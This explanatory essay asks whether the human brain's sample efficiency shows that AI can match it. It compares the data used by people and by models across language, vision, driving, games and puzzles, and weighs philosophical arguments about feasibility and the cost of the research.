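# Does the human brain's sample efficiency guarantee that AI can match it, and what would the research cost?

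## What is being claimed when the brain is called an existence proof?

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. People are much more sample-efficient than current AI systems. A child becomes a fluent speaker after hearing a tiny fraction of the number of words that companies use to train a language model, a computer system that produces text by predicting it. Many people therefore treat the brain as an existence proof, an argument that something is possible because an instance of it already exists. They reason that if one physical system can learn so much from so little data, engineers should be able to build another. Others accept that this is possible but reply that the brain's existence doesn't show how much the research would cost. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, reported in October that investors had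 put $1 billion into a laboratory less than a year old that aims to train AI with less data and computing.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. If another learner needed 2,000 hours to pass the same driving test, the teenager would be 100 times more sample efficient at driving. This ratio is meaningful only if both learners are held to the same level of skill, and it depends on what counts as data. Before the first lesson, the teenager has spent some 16 years seeing, moving and judging distances, which can be counted or left out. A lifetime comparison sets all the data a person meets by adulthood against all the data in a model's training. A new-skill comparison counts only the extra data that an already educated person and an already trained model each need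 to learn one new skill.

Sample efficiency doesn't count computing, energy or money. Patel illustrates this in a later essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, with a game-playing program called EfficientZero. If the program and a human novice each had two hours with an unfamiliar Atari game, the program would probably beat the novice. But it plays dozens of simulated games internally for each step in the real game. Whether it is more sample efficient than the novice depends on whether the simulated games count as data. Researchers who study such programs usually count only play in the real game.

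### How a current model learns

A language model is a neural network, essentially a very long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. People often compare a parameter loosely to a synapse, a connection between two brain cells. The model processes text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024, has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words.

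Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The parameters start out random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software then compares this forecast with the token that did come next and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. It repeats the step across the whole body of text. The quantity that all this shifting reduces is the loss, the model's average prediction error. For a text of N tokens, where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second and so on:

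L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If the model gave the correct token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the sum in this formula, before the division by N. A correct token given 10% adds 2.30, and one given 100% adds nothing. No person has to mark the answers, because each passage already contains them. A model could in principle lower its loss by memorising its training text, so developers measure the loss on text they kept out of training. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls that figure the basis of pretraining progress. In this setting, a more sample-efficient model reaches the same loss on unseen text after training on fewer tokens.

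Reinforcement learning comes later and works by trial and reward instead of by copying examples. A developer sets a task with a checkable result, such as adding a missing feature to a piece of software. The model attempts each task hundreds to thousands of times, by Patel's account. A program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices in the successful ones more likely. If the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reward, which is one reason companies pay experts to write worked examples for it to copy first. The tasks must also be repeatable, and an election or a court case happens only once. A thousand copies of a model can work on a thousand identical copies of a software project, but Patel points out that an online shop would block a thousand bots trying out its checkout page.

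A model's parameters normally stay fixed after release, but the model can still pick up a task from material in its prompt. For example, a user who pastes in a company's style guide will get text that follows it. This in-context learning relies on a temporary store that grows with every token the model reads. In Llama 3 70B, the store grows by 320 kilobytes per token, according to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. At 16 bits each, the model's 70 billion parameters hold about 1.1 trillion bits, or 0.075 bits for each of its 15 trillion training tokens, which is about 35 million times less. Patel uses this difference in storage, which is not a measure of skill, to explain why models learn efficiently within a session and so inefficiently in training.

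A model's parameters do not change with what it learns in a session. Continual learning refers to methods that would turn experience on the job into lasting changes. Patel regards continual learning and sample efficiency as closely connected problems because any one job supplies so little data.

### The exchange of June 2026

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) offers sample efficiency as one definition of intelligence. He doubts that training has become much more sample efficient in recent years, and thinks AI companies have mostly broadened and improved the data.

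Patel's main comparison was between the roughly 200 million tokens of language that he estimated a person meets by adulthood and the tens to hundreds of trillions on which companies train the leading models. He called this "close to a million fold difference". He also wrote that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, whereas companies employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have. He considered whether evolution, the senses or the size of the brain could explain the gap and thought that none of them could. He concluded that people seem to be "on a different scaling curve altogether". The phrase refers to scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters and its amount of data. Patel meant that enlarging today's models would not bring them to human sample efficiency.

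He did not claim that the inefficiency makes AI a bad business. A company can train on far more data than a human student would need and still make money, because it pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. He thought the difficulty was with jobs that regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He said the laboratories planned to address those by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency, but he left open whether that could work.

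Patel later tested the part of the argument about where progress had come from. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using different combinations of publicly known model designs and public collections of training text from 2019 to 2025, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data over that period cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model design cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their training runs were small, at most 10¹⁹ FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation). They measured savings in computing, so their results do not show how many fewer tokens a newer design needs.

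Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open language models, replied in a comment under the essay. He thought the "obsession with continual learning / sample efficiency" was leading the field in the wrong direction, and compared it to spending a career fixing one's weaknesses instead of building on one's strengths. He granted that "there is an existence proof in the human brain" but added that "it doesn't by any means guarantee that that'll be the most interesting AI". The $100 trillion figure comes from his next sentence, which says that reaching human-like learning "may require $100T of R&D on chips and AI methods".

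In the rest of his comment, he wrote that the models about to arrive, which use existing technology, would obviously be extremely transformative. He therefore thought the leading laboratories were right to move as fast as possible along their present path, which he judged good for progress and mixed for safety and geopolitics. He took phrases such as "automating white-collar work" to be the laboratories' guesses about a future that is very hard to picture. He would welcome a solution to sample efficiency, but he wrote that dwelling on it means trying to predict when a scientific breakthrough will happen. He also said that Patel's preoccupation with human intelligence ran against the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods that use more computing eventually outperform methods built on human insight.

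Lambert said that the brain's example does not guarantee that a machine with human sample efficiency will be the most interesting kind of AI. He did not say that such a machine can't be built, or that it probably won't be, so someone could agree with him and still be certain that engineers will build one. In an earlier disagreement with Patel, he used a comparison from aviation, saying that the industry has stopped trying to build a bird and is turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. Birds proved that flight was possible, but the aircraft that changed the world fly without flapping their wings as birds do.

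He did not explain how he arrived at $100 trillion. He also gave no time span, did not divide the sum between chips and methods, and did not state how sample efficient a machine would have to be for the research to count as finished. He used the word "may", so read literally, his claim is only that the research could cost that much, which allows for a much lower cost.

Patel agreed that the current approach is working and is very valuable, and that it makes sense for laboratories to keep scaling it rather than scrap it in the hope of a fundamental breakthrough. But he said that thinking through the differences between AI and human abilities teaches us what people will have to solve before they reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the breadth of human ability. He also argued from Lambert's optimism that if models can be this useful and powerful without learning as efficiently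 as people do, AIs that also had this ability would be "far scarier and wilder". They would combine it with the advantages digital minds already have: greater speed, room for vastly more data and better coordination with one another. He did not address the $100 trillion.

### Possibility, cost and worth

The exchange conflates three questions that need different kinds of evidence: whether machines can be as sample efficient as people, what it would cost to find out how, and whether that research is worth doing.

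The existence proof is an argument about what is possible. A human brain reaches adult competence on a certain amount of data, and the brain is a physical system, so at least one physical system can learn that efficiently. Concluding that a machine could do the same requires a further premise, that people can reproduce in hardware or software whatever makes the brain so efficient. Neither man challenged that premise in June. Their argument was about what to do if it is true.

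We can know that something exists without knowing how much it would cost to find. In any group of 367 people, at least two share a birthday, since a year has at most 366 days, but identifying them requires asking people their birthdays. Lambert's $100 trillion figure is about the cost of the search. Someone could accept it and still be certain that a sample-efficient machine is possible, so pointing to the brain again doesn't refute it. Evidence about the cost has to come from elsewhere, such as past research spending and the computing that experiments would need.

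The cost also depends on who does the searching, and Patel has changed his mind about this since June. Patel (2026) wrote in November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030, because he thinks AI systems will soon match the best human AI researchers and squeeze many years of progress into one. He expects the gap to close sooner than he did, but he has not withdrawn his claim about it. Eleven days later he still named how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game as one of the key ways they differ from current AI.

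Most of Lambert's comment is about whether the goal is worth pursuing. A goal can be feasible and affordable and still be a poor use of money if spending the same amount on existing methods would bring more. That could be true even if the research cost far less than $100 trillion. Patel's replies only partly address this. His point about learning what remains to be solved is a reason to study the gap, which costs little, and he had already agreed that laboratories should keep scaling what they have. His point about digital minds that learn as efficiently as people suggests that success would matter enormously. But he also uses the word "scarier", and someone who shares that fear could take it as a reason to leave the problem unsolved.

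## How much more data do machines need than people?

Estimates range from millions of times as much data as people need to less than people need. Tesla's self-driving cars have driven about 17 million times as many miles as a teenager does in practice, while language models learned eight short statements from their prompts with about a fifth as much data as people needed. Comparing the language used to train a model with what a person encounters over a lifetime gives ratios from the thousands to about a million. The ratios for learning a new skill vary even more. In some controlled tests the gap is small, and in others models now need less experience than people.

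### A lifetime of words

Patel's estimate in *The data black hole at the center of AI* assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 32,000 words a day, 11.7 million a year and about 210 million by the age of 18. A training set of 10 trillion tokens is roughly 48,000 times larger, and one of 100 trillion roughly 480,000 times. Patel's "close to a million fold" would require about 200 trillion tokens. These ratios count each word as one token. At three quarters of a word per token, 210 million words make 280 million tokens, and the ratios drop to about 36,000 and 360,000.

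Many companies keep the size of their training sets secret, but a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong lists some that developers have published: 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. Those are 54,000 to 143,000 times as large as 280 million tokens.

Estimates of how many words people take in are uncertain too. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023) set rough upper and lower bounds in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*. At the upper end, the people around a child produce about a million words a month, which is almost exactly Patel's rate. A 20-year-old who has also read two or three books a week since childhood might have heard and read 400 million words. At the lower end, a child in a home with little talk hears about 100,000 words a month. That adds up to 6 million words by the age of five and, without reading,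 about 30 million by 20.

Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens are about 30 trillion words. That is 75,000 times as many as the keen reader has encountered and a million times as many as the 20-year-old from the quiet home has heard. The second ratio is a better guide to what learning requires because, as Frank notes, children who hear much less language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school. So Patel's figure of a million is about right for some people, even when calculated from a training set whose size has been published.

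Frank estimated that models get 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as children and at least 1,000 times as much as the most literate adults. The largest training set he could cite at the time had 3.6 trillion tokens. The ratio has since grown about elevenfold because companies collected more text, not because models became worse at learning. Newer models know far more than the ones Frank described, and in some respects more than any 18-year-old, so the lifetime ratio compares learners of unequal skill.

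One way round this is to fix the amount of data and compare the skill that results. Entrants in the BabyLM challenge train the best language model they can on a supplied collection of 10 million or 100 million words. The larger collection has about as many words as a child has met by the age of 12 or 13. The models start with random parameters and learn only by changing them, so BabyLM is directly relevant to the lifetime comparison.

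Frank wrote in 2023 that models trained on human amounts of language could produce at best incoherent autocomplete and couldn't learn from their prompts at all, while a five-year-old with less data could hold a conversation. He also mentioned a more hopeful result, in which small models showed surprising competence after training on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But a large language model had written the stories, so the small models benefited indirectly from its much larger training set.

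BabyLM has also tested one popular explanation of the gap, that adults give children language in a helpful order, from simple to complex. Entrants who ordered their training text this way gained little, according to the LessWrong essay. But the challenge can't settle whether the learning method is at fault. Frank worried that even the best design might fail on this kind of text, because it contains so little of the coherent conversation children hear about things in front of both speakers. The largest collection of transcripts of such conversation is too small to train a large language model.

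### Counting what a child sees

Words are a small part of what a child takes in. In slides for a 2024 talk at Harvard, the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated how much visual data a four-year-old has received. He assumed 2 million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, over 16,000 waking hours:

2,000,000 × 10 bytes × (16,000 × 3,600) ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,150 terabytes

A training set of 10 trillion tokens, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 20 terabytes. By this count, the child has had 57 times more data than the language model.

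The LessWrong essay keeps LeCun's method but corrects his inputs. It draws on 2006 work, suggested by Byrnes, in which Koch and colleagues measured how much information cells in guinea-pig retinas transmit when exposed to natural scenes. From this they estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through roughly a million cells, or 10 bits a second per fibre, where LeCun had assumed 80. The essay also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. These changes reduce the total rate from 160 million bits a second to 12 million. At that rate, the eyes deliver about 300 terabytes over the roughly 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12.

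The size of the text also depends on how it is measured. Forty trillion tokens take up 80 terabytes in storage. But text is predictable, and at one bit of information per character, they contain only about 20 terabytes of information.

| Measure | Person | Model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words to age 18 | 280 million tokens | 10 to 100 trillion tokens | Model, by 36,000 to 360,000 times |
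| Vision to age 12, LeCun's inputs | 3,450 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Person, by 170 times |
| Vision to age 12, corrected, against stored text | 300 terabytes | 80 terabytes | Person, by 4 times |
| Vision to age 12, corrected, against information in text | 300 terabytes | 20 terabytes | Person, by 15 times |

Patel instead puts all the sensory data of a childhood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. That would still leave the model with far more data than the person, 100 to 1,000 times as much if the figure is 100 billion. He doesn't show how he converted sight and sound into tokens, but 100 billion over 18 years is about 260 tokens per waking second. At 16 bits a token, that is about 4,200 bits a second, nearly 3,000 times less than the corrected rate for the eyes alone. The two estimates differ in how much of what reaches the eye they count as data.

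Counting raw bits doesn't show how much more data machines need than people, because bits don't measure how much there is to learn. A detuned television produces information, in the technical sense, at a very high rate, because no dot on the screen helps to predict the next, but a child who watched it for 12 years would learn nothing. A child who stares at a classroom wall for an hour learns little after the first minute, though the optic nerve keeps sending signals. The measurement by Koch and colleagues accounts for compression in the retina, but not for the sameness of what people see over hours and days. By contrast, a few hundred bits of textbook text can give the result of an experiment that took a laboratory years. People also choose where to look and what to ask, so some of their data covers exactly what they don't yet know, while a model in pretraining takes whatever text comes next.

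Patel and Byrnes both reply that sensory data can't be what makes people capable, because people who lack much of it think as well as others. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory. Yet he describes people born blind, and deafblind people, as "basically just as smart and competent" as others, except at tasks that need the missing sense. If he is right about the 99%, a blind 12-year-old has received about 3 terabytes, less than a sixth of the information in the text of a large training set, so machines would again be using more data than people.

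The strength of this reply depends on that 99%. According to a guess in the LessWrong essay, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of bodily position together might add as much data as vision does. A blind child would then still receive hundreds of terabytes, and the example would show only that no particular sense is necessary. It would still weaken LeCun's comparison. His 57-fold advantage counts only data from the optic nerve, so it can't explain how children learn to reason if blind children learn to do so just as well.

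Patel makes a similar argument about deaf people who communicate by signing and reading. He says they take in far less than 200 million tokens of language, but he gives no count. Signing is also language, so a deaf child in a family of fluent signers may receive as much of it as a hearing child. The children from quiet homes whom Frank describes are a firmer example of people developing general intelligence from little language.

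Many current models also train on images. Byrnes argues that if we count what a person sees, we should count those images too, in every row of the table. He suspects that they would add a great deal to the model's total.

### Learning to drive

Outside language, the most common example is driving. Patel's figure of 20 hours of practice for a teenager comes to 600 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with the company's supervised self-driving software. Waymo's total is about 330,000 times the teenager's, and Tesla's is about 17 million times.

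Patel says that even if the teenager's 16 years of physical experience count as training, the companies have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's 10 billion miles took about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as long, which fits his claim. Waymo's 200 million miles took under 7 million hours, about 70 times as long. Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles, and each billion adds another 33 million hours, so its ratio depends on whether simulation counts. Miles driven are only a rough measure of training data, because a company can discard thousands of uneventful hours on the motorway.

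Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of lessons with the driving data from a company's whole fleet. His fairer test would give a general learning program the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then 30 hours in a real car with minimal instruction. He argues that no existing program could pass, since a company that had one would have used it instead of doing what Waymo and Tesla have done. The essay's author partly disagreed. He gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Even that is hundreds of times more driving practice than a teenager gets.

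Patel sees the same problem in robotics. A person can learn to control an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. Developers have collected millions of hours of demonstrations, but he says robots trained on them still can't do complex, open-ended work. These are among the clearest cases where the new-skill gap remains wide, although nobody has tested them in controlled experiments.

### Two hours of Atari

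Video games allow tighter control because a researcher can limit a program to a fixed amount of play. Early successful programs had no such limit. AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, imitated about 18 years' worth of human games. It then played itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, by the LessWrong essay's calculation, before reaching the top league. People can become competitive in well under a year.

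Atari 100k is a test designed around scarcity. A program gets 100,000 steps, about two hours of real-time play, in each of 26 old Atari games. Researchers then put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (program's score − score of random play) ÷ (human score − score of random play)

Random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 program that plans with a learned simulator of each game, had a mean score of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. Its developers described this as superhuman performance within two hours.

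The average hides how uneven the results were. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 of the 26 games and lost in the other 11. These are approximate scores from six of them, as given in the LessWrong essay:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Demon Attack | 23,000 | 2,000 |
| Alien | 1,500 | 7,100 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
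| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

A game's normalised score can hardly fall below 0, however badly the program plays, but it has no upper limit. Asterix alone contributes about 7, enough to offset several games as bad as Private Eye. In nine of the games, the human reference beat every program in the comparison. Those games mostly involve long searches for rare rewards, or mazes that a player has to explore systematically. The program's easy wins came in fast arcade games that award points constantly.

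Atari 100k is a new-skill comparison in which the program learns by changing its parameters. People start with an advantage because they recognise a ladder, a key or a monster on sight, while the program begins knowing nothing. Human players slowed severely when researchers disguised such objects. The program, however, can practise in its simulator between real moves. Byrnes doubts that much can be learned about the human gap from results obtained this way. Because a person rehearsing a game mentally stops paying attention to the world, he regards mental practice as replacing experience, not adding to it, and would count the simulated games too. When only real play is counted, as is usual, the gap has closed for a little over half of these games.

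### People and models learning the same sentences

Han and McClelland, in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don’t* (2025), gave people and language models identical material to learn. They invented a ranking of how well five famous Americans (Einstein, Presley, Lincoln, Roosevelt and Kennedy) played chess. Learners saw only eight statements, each comparing neighbours in the ranking, such as whether Lincoln was better than Einstein, and had to answer true or false. The two names in each pair always appeared in the same order. The researchers then tested all the pairs, including ones with the names reversed and ones that required a chain of reasoning, such as working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C.

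They recruited 72 people and tested three models from 2024, each with about 70 billion parameters. They taught the models in two ways. One was fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples, and it changed some of the model's parameters. The other was to put the statements and correct answers in the model's prompt, which left its parameters unchanged.

People needed about ten passes through the eight statements to exceed 90% accuracy on them. Fine-tuned models needed 35, or 3.5 times as many, and models that learned in context, with the statements in their prompts, needed two, or a fifth as many. Both ratios for this new skill are far from those in the lifetime comparison. The fine-tuning figure depends on settings such as how far each training step moves the parameters, and the researchers tried only a few combinations.

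The test stage showed a difference that learning speed had not. Fine-tuned models remembered all the original statements perfectly, better than the people did, but were no better than chance when the names were reversed. Over the whole test, the models scored 79% when the ranking put Einstein above Presley and 73% when it put Presley above Einstein, while people scored 90% and 86%. The human scores exclude a quarter of the participants, who had not learned the original statements well enough, whereas every fine-tuned model had. Excluding them raises the human average, but it doesn't explain why models with perfect recall failed on a simple reversal.

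The models did better when the statements were in their prompts, but still worse than people. The most successful participants reported that they had combined the separate statements into one ranked list in their heads, without anyone suggesting it. One of the models answered almost perfectly when Han and McClelland put such a list in its prompt, so it could use a good summary of the evidence even though it hadn't made one itself.

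These were 2024 models, and the newer ones in the next two tests write such summaries for themselves. The experiment is still useful because it separates the two ways a model can learn. Much of what people call the gap in new skills is a gap in fine-tuning, which takes more repetition and gives the model less general knowledge.

### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games designed to measure how efficiently a player learns something new. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover by experimenting what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, so it measures sample efficiency in a new skill almost directly.

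Machines did very badly at first. The best result on a six-game preview from July 2025 was 12.58%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), which still described interactive learning as unsolved in early 2026. Every leading model scored below 1% on the full test when it came out that spring, R&D World reported. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%.

By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares it with about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles. The human baseline for each game level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it. In a run at its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than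 machines, even after machines could finish the games.

The 99.9% score depended on what information Astra retained. Under the standard conditions, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes, its best score was 62.7%. It reached 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In both cases the parameters stayed fixed, so everything Astra learned about a game was in its context. Its notes recorded objects, rules and plans in a compact code it had made up. Astra did this unprompted, and it resembles what the best participants in Han and McClelland's experiment did.

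On this measure, the new-skill gap has reversed. The result covers small, closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, and ARC Prize doesn't regard it as proof of general intelligence. It also doesn't account for how much similar material Astra met in training, or for the participants' earlier experience. The measure counts actions but not the thinking behind them. Astra's run at 99.9% cost about $19,000 in computing, while ARC Prize paid each participant $115 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game completed.

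The research group Epoch AI runs a longer test of learning from practice. It uses part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a little-known card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness. An experienced person takes two to four hours to play through that part once and can achieve up to 21 objectives. The models get the rules, a way to look up cards and a place to keep notes. In the current version of the test, they play ten times and are told that only the last two count.

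In July the test showed almost no learning. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) followed three leading models for up to 30 playthroughs, and their scores stayed roughly flat and far below an expert's 20 objectives. The models kept making the same tactical mistake of chasing objectives while ignoring the hazards that wear a player down. They also tried few of the available card decks, although the choice of deck can double the achievable score. Newer models did better than older ones only because they started better, and a good first game is weak evidence about learning because it reflects what a model already knew.

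That summer Epoch AI paid 15 people to learn the game under similar conditions, and 13 of them stayed with it. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored perfectly in more than half its attempts. Epoch AI found that it was exploiting one overpowered card, which the top human player had also used, and banned the card. Astra's average score without the card was still above the human median.

To separate learning from a strong start, Epoch AI compares a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou later reported in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini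 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs.

The "almost" may slightly understate how well the models compare with people. Epoch AI measures each person's learning against their own first two games, because nobody can forget the game. The participants knew those games wouldn't count, so some may not have been trying for a high score, which would make their later improvement look larger. But the sample was only 13 people, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and some had played the game before.

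Like ARC-AGI-3, the board game tests learning in context. The models improve by writing notes and summarizing what has happened so far, and this text has to be good enough to guide the next game. An outside audit that Epoch AI commissioned in July found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. The latest gains came without any change to a model's parameters, so a model restarted without its notes is back at its first game, while a person who has played ten times is still a better player the following week.

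## What does the existence of the brain prove about machines?

Some of the gaps between people and machines have closed, but machines still need far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive. People who expect engineers to close that gap too usually point to the brain. Written out in full, their argument has five premises:

1. People reach adult competence from a small amount of data.
2. The brain does this by physical processes.
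3. A computer could carry out those processes, or others with the same effect.
4. People could afford a computer powerful enough to run them.
5. Researchers can find the right program.

If all five are true, people can build a machine that learns from as little data as they do.

Watching people learn gives direct evidence for only the first premise, and how much data they use depends on whether we count what evolution has built into a newborn. The evidence that nothing nonphysical is at work has to come from biology and physics. The claim that a computer could do the same needs an argument about what computers can simulate. Whether that would be affordable depends on how much computing it takes and what chips cost. The last premise needs evidence about how hard the search is, which nobody can get by looking at a finished brain.

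Someone who is 90% sure of each of the last four premises, given the ones before it, should be only about 66% sure of the conclusion based on this argument alone (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Lambert's $100 trillion figure, for chips and methods, concerns only the last two premises.

### Copying the brain

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives two arguments that human-level AI is achievable. One relies on emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce a person's behavior. He argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. Since an emulation would be a human-level AI, he concludes that human-level AI will come unless a disaster, a ban or a lack of interest prevents it.

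In support, Chalmers points out that every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that interact according to physical laws, and that the brain seems to be no exception. He also argues that a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, and so can emulate any machine made of them. He allows centuries for someone to emulate a brain this way.

The argument applies to sample efficiency with little change. How quickly a person learns a new board game is part of their behavior, so an emulation that learned much more slowly would be inaccurate. Copying the brain would also spare engineers most of the work of discovering how it learns, but they would need a way to scan it in enough detail and would need to know which details matter.

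One objection to the argument, from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, is that even a perfect imitation of the brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. That is the right measure for sample efficiency, because a machine that learned to drive in 20 hours would match a human learner's sample efficiency whether or not it understood anything.

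Roger Penrose held that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a device that uses the same processes, since his own argument doesn't require the machine to be an ordinary computer. The cost of such a device would be even harder to estimate, because nobody has built hardware of that kind. Chalmers thinks the most important remaining objection is that something nonphysical helps to control behaviour. He sees little evidence for this but doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

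Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that the brain is physical but deny that a computer could reproduce what it does. They object that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system, is an unproven conjecture. They also argue that a simulation needs equations and a starting state, and that nobody can take the measurements this would require for a brain. By their account, the simulation would have to specify about 10²⁶ interacting particles, along with the surroundings that the brain constantly exchanges energy and information with.

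They are right that the principle is unproved, and that alone means the brain's being physical doesn't guarantee that it is computable. The point about particles is weaker. A fever or a cup of coffee changes the state of a huge number of particles in the brain, yet the person can still learn a card game. Learning therefore can't depend on the exact state of every particle, and Chalmers's definition of emulation requires only approximately the same behaviour.

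How much detail an emulation could leave out is unknown, and the cost depends heavily on it. According to figures cited by Shulman and Bostrom (2012) in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, a very simple model of one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second, and an electrically realistic one takes 1.2 million. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. The most detailed models therefore need about ten million times as much computation as the simplest, so emulating a brain could be possible in principle but unaffordable.

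Landgrebe and Smith's broader argument, which would apply to any learning machine, concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if watching one example of it for long enough reveals the same averages as watching many examples at once. Their example of a process without this property is a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5% a round, but one person who keeps playing can expect to lose about 5% a round in the long run, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95. Machine learning relies on new situations resembling the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life keeps changing in ways that break this assumption, so no amount of past data can be adequate.

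Here the brain is a good counterexample. A child grows up in the same changing world and has only the past to learn from. If changing conditions made human-level learning impossible for every physical system, children couldn't manage it either. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that the brain copes by means that nobody can model mathematically. But evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model of it, and engineers train neural networks without first writing equations for everything the networks will do. If Landgrebe and Smith are right about models, engineers may be unable to copy a brain, but they could still build an efficient learner another way.

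### What evolution's success shows

Chalmers's other argument is about how hard it would be to find the program. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or foresight. Engineers can plan, compare designs and abandon bad ideas, so they should be able to produce it much faster. Chalmers thinks this makes at least a preliminary case, though he notes that one possible objection is that evolution may have depended on luck.

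He did not take either argument to mean that the work was nearly done. In 2010 he considered software the main bottleneck and wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2100 at somewhat more than half.

Shulman and Bostrom examine how much luck evolution might have needed to produce intelligence. Suppose that intelligence evolves on most planets with life, or that it needs so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, every civilisation that looks into its own past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet. Similarly, a journalist who interviews only lottery winners will find that all of them won, whatever the odds were. Because of this observation selection effect, the fact that intelligence evolved here is, by itself, weak evidence of how hard it was to produce.

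Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up and find you are in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% would be after tails:

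P(heads) = (½ × 1) ÷ (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your own existence as evidence that many people exist. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see your room number. Seeing the number makes the odds even.

Self-indication and self-sampling lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Self-indication favours the hypothesis that it evolves easily by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because that hypothesis implies that many more observers like us exist. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured extreme luck by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve. But the same reasoning would also make someone certain that infinitely many observers like us exist, provided they had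 given the idea any chance beforehand. Anyone who finds that too extravagant is left with self-sampling, under which the fact that people evolved doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily or only by extreme luck.

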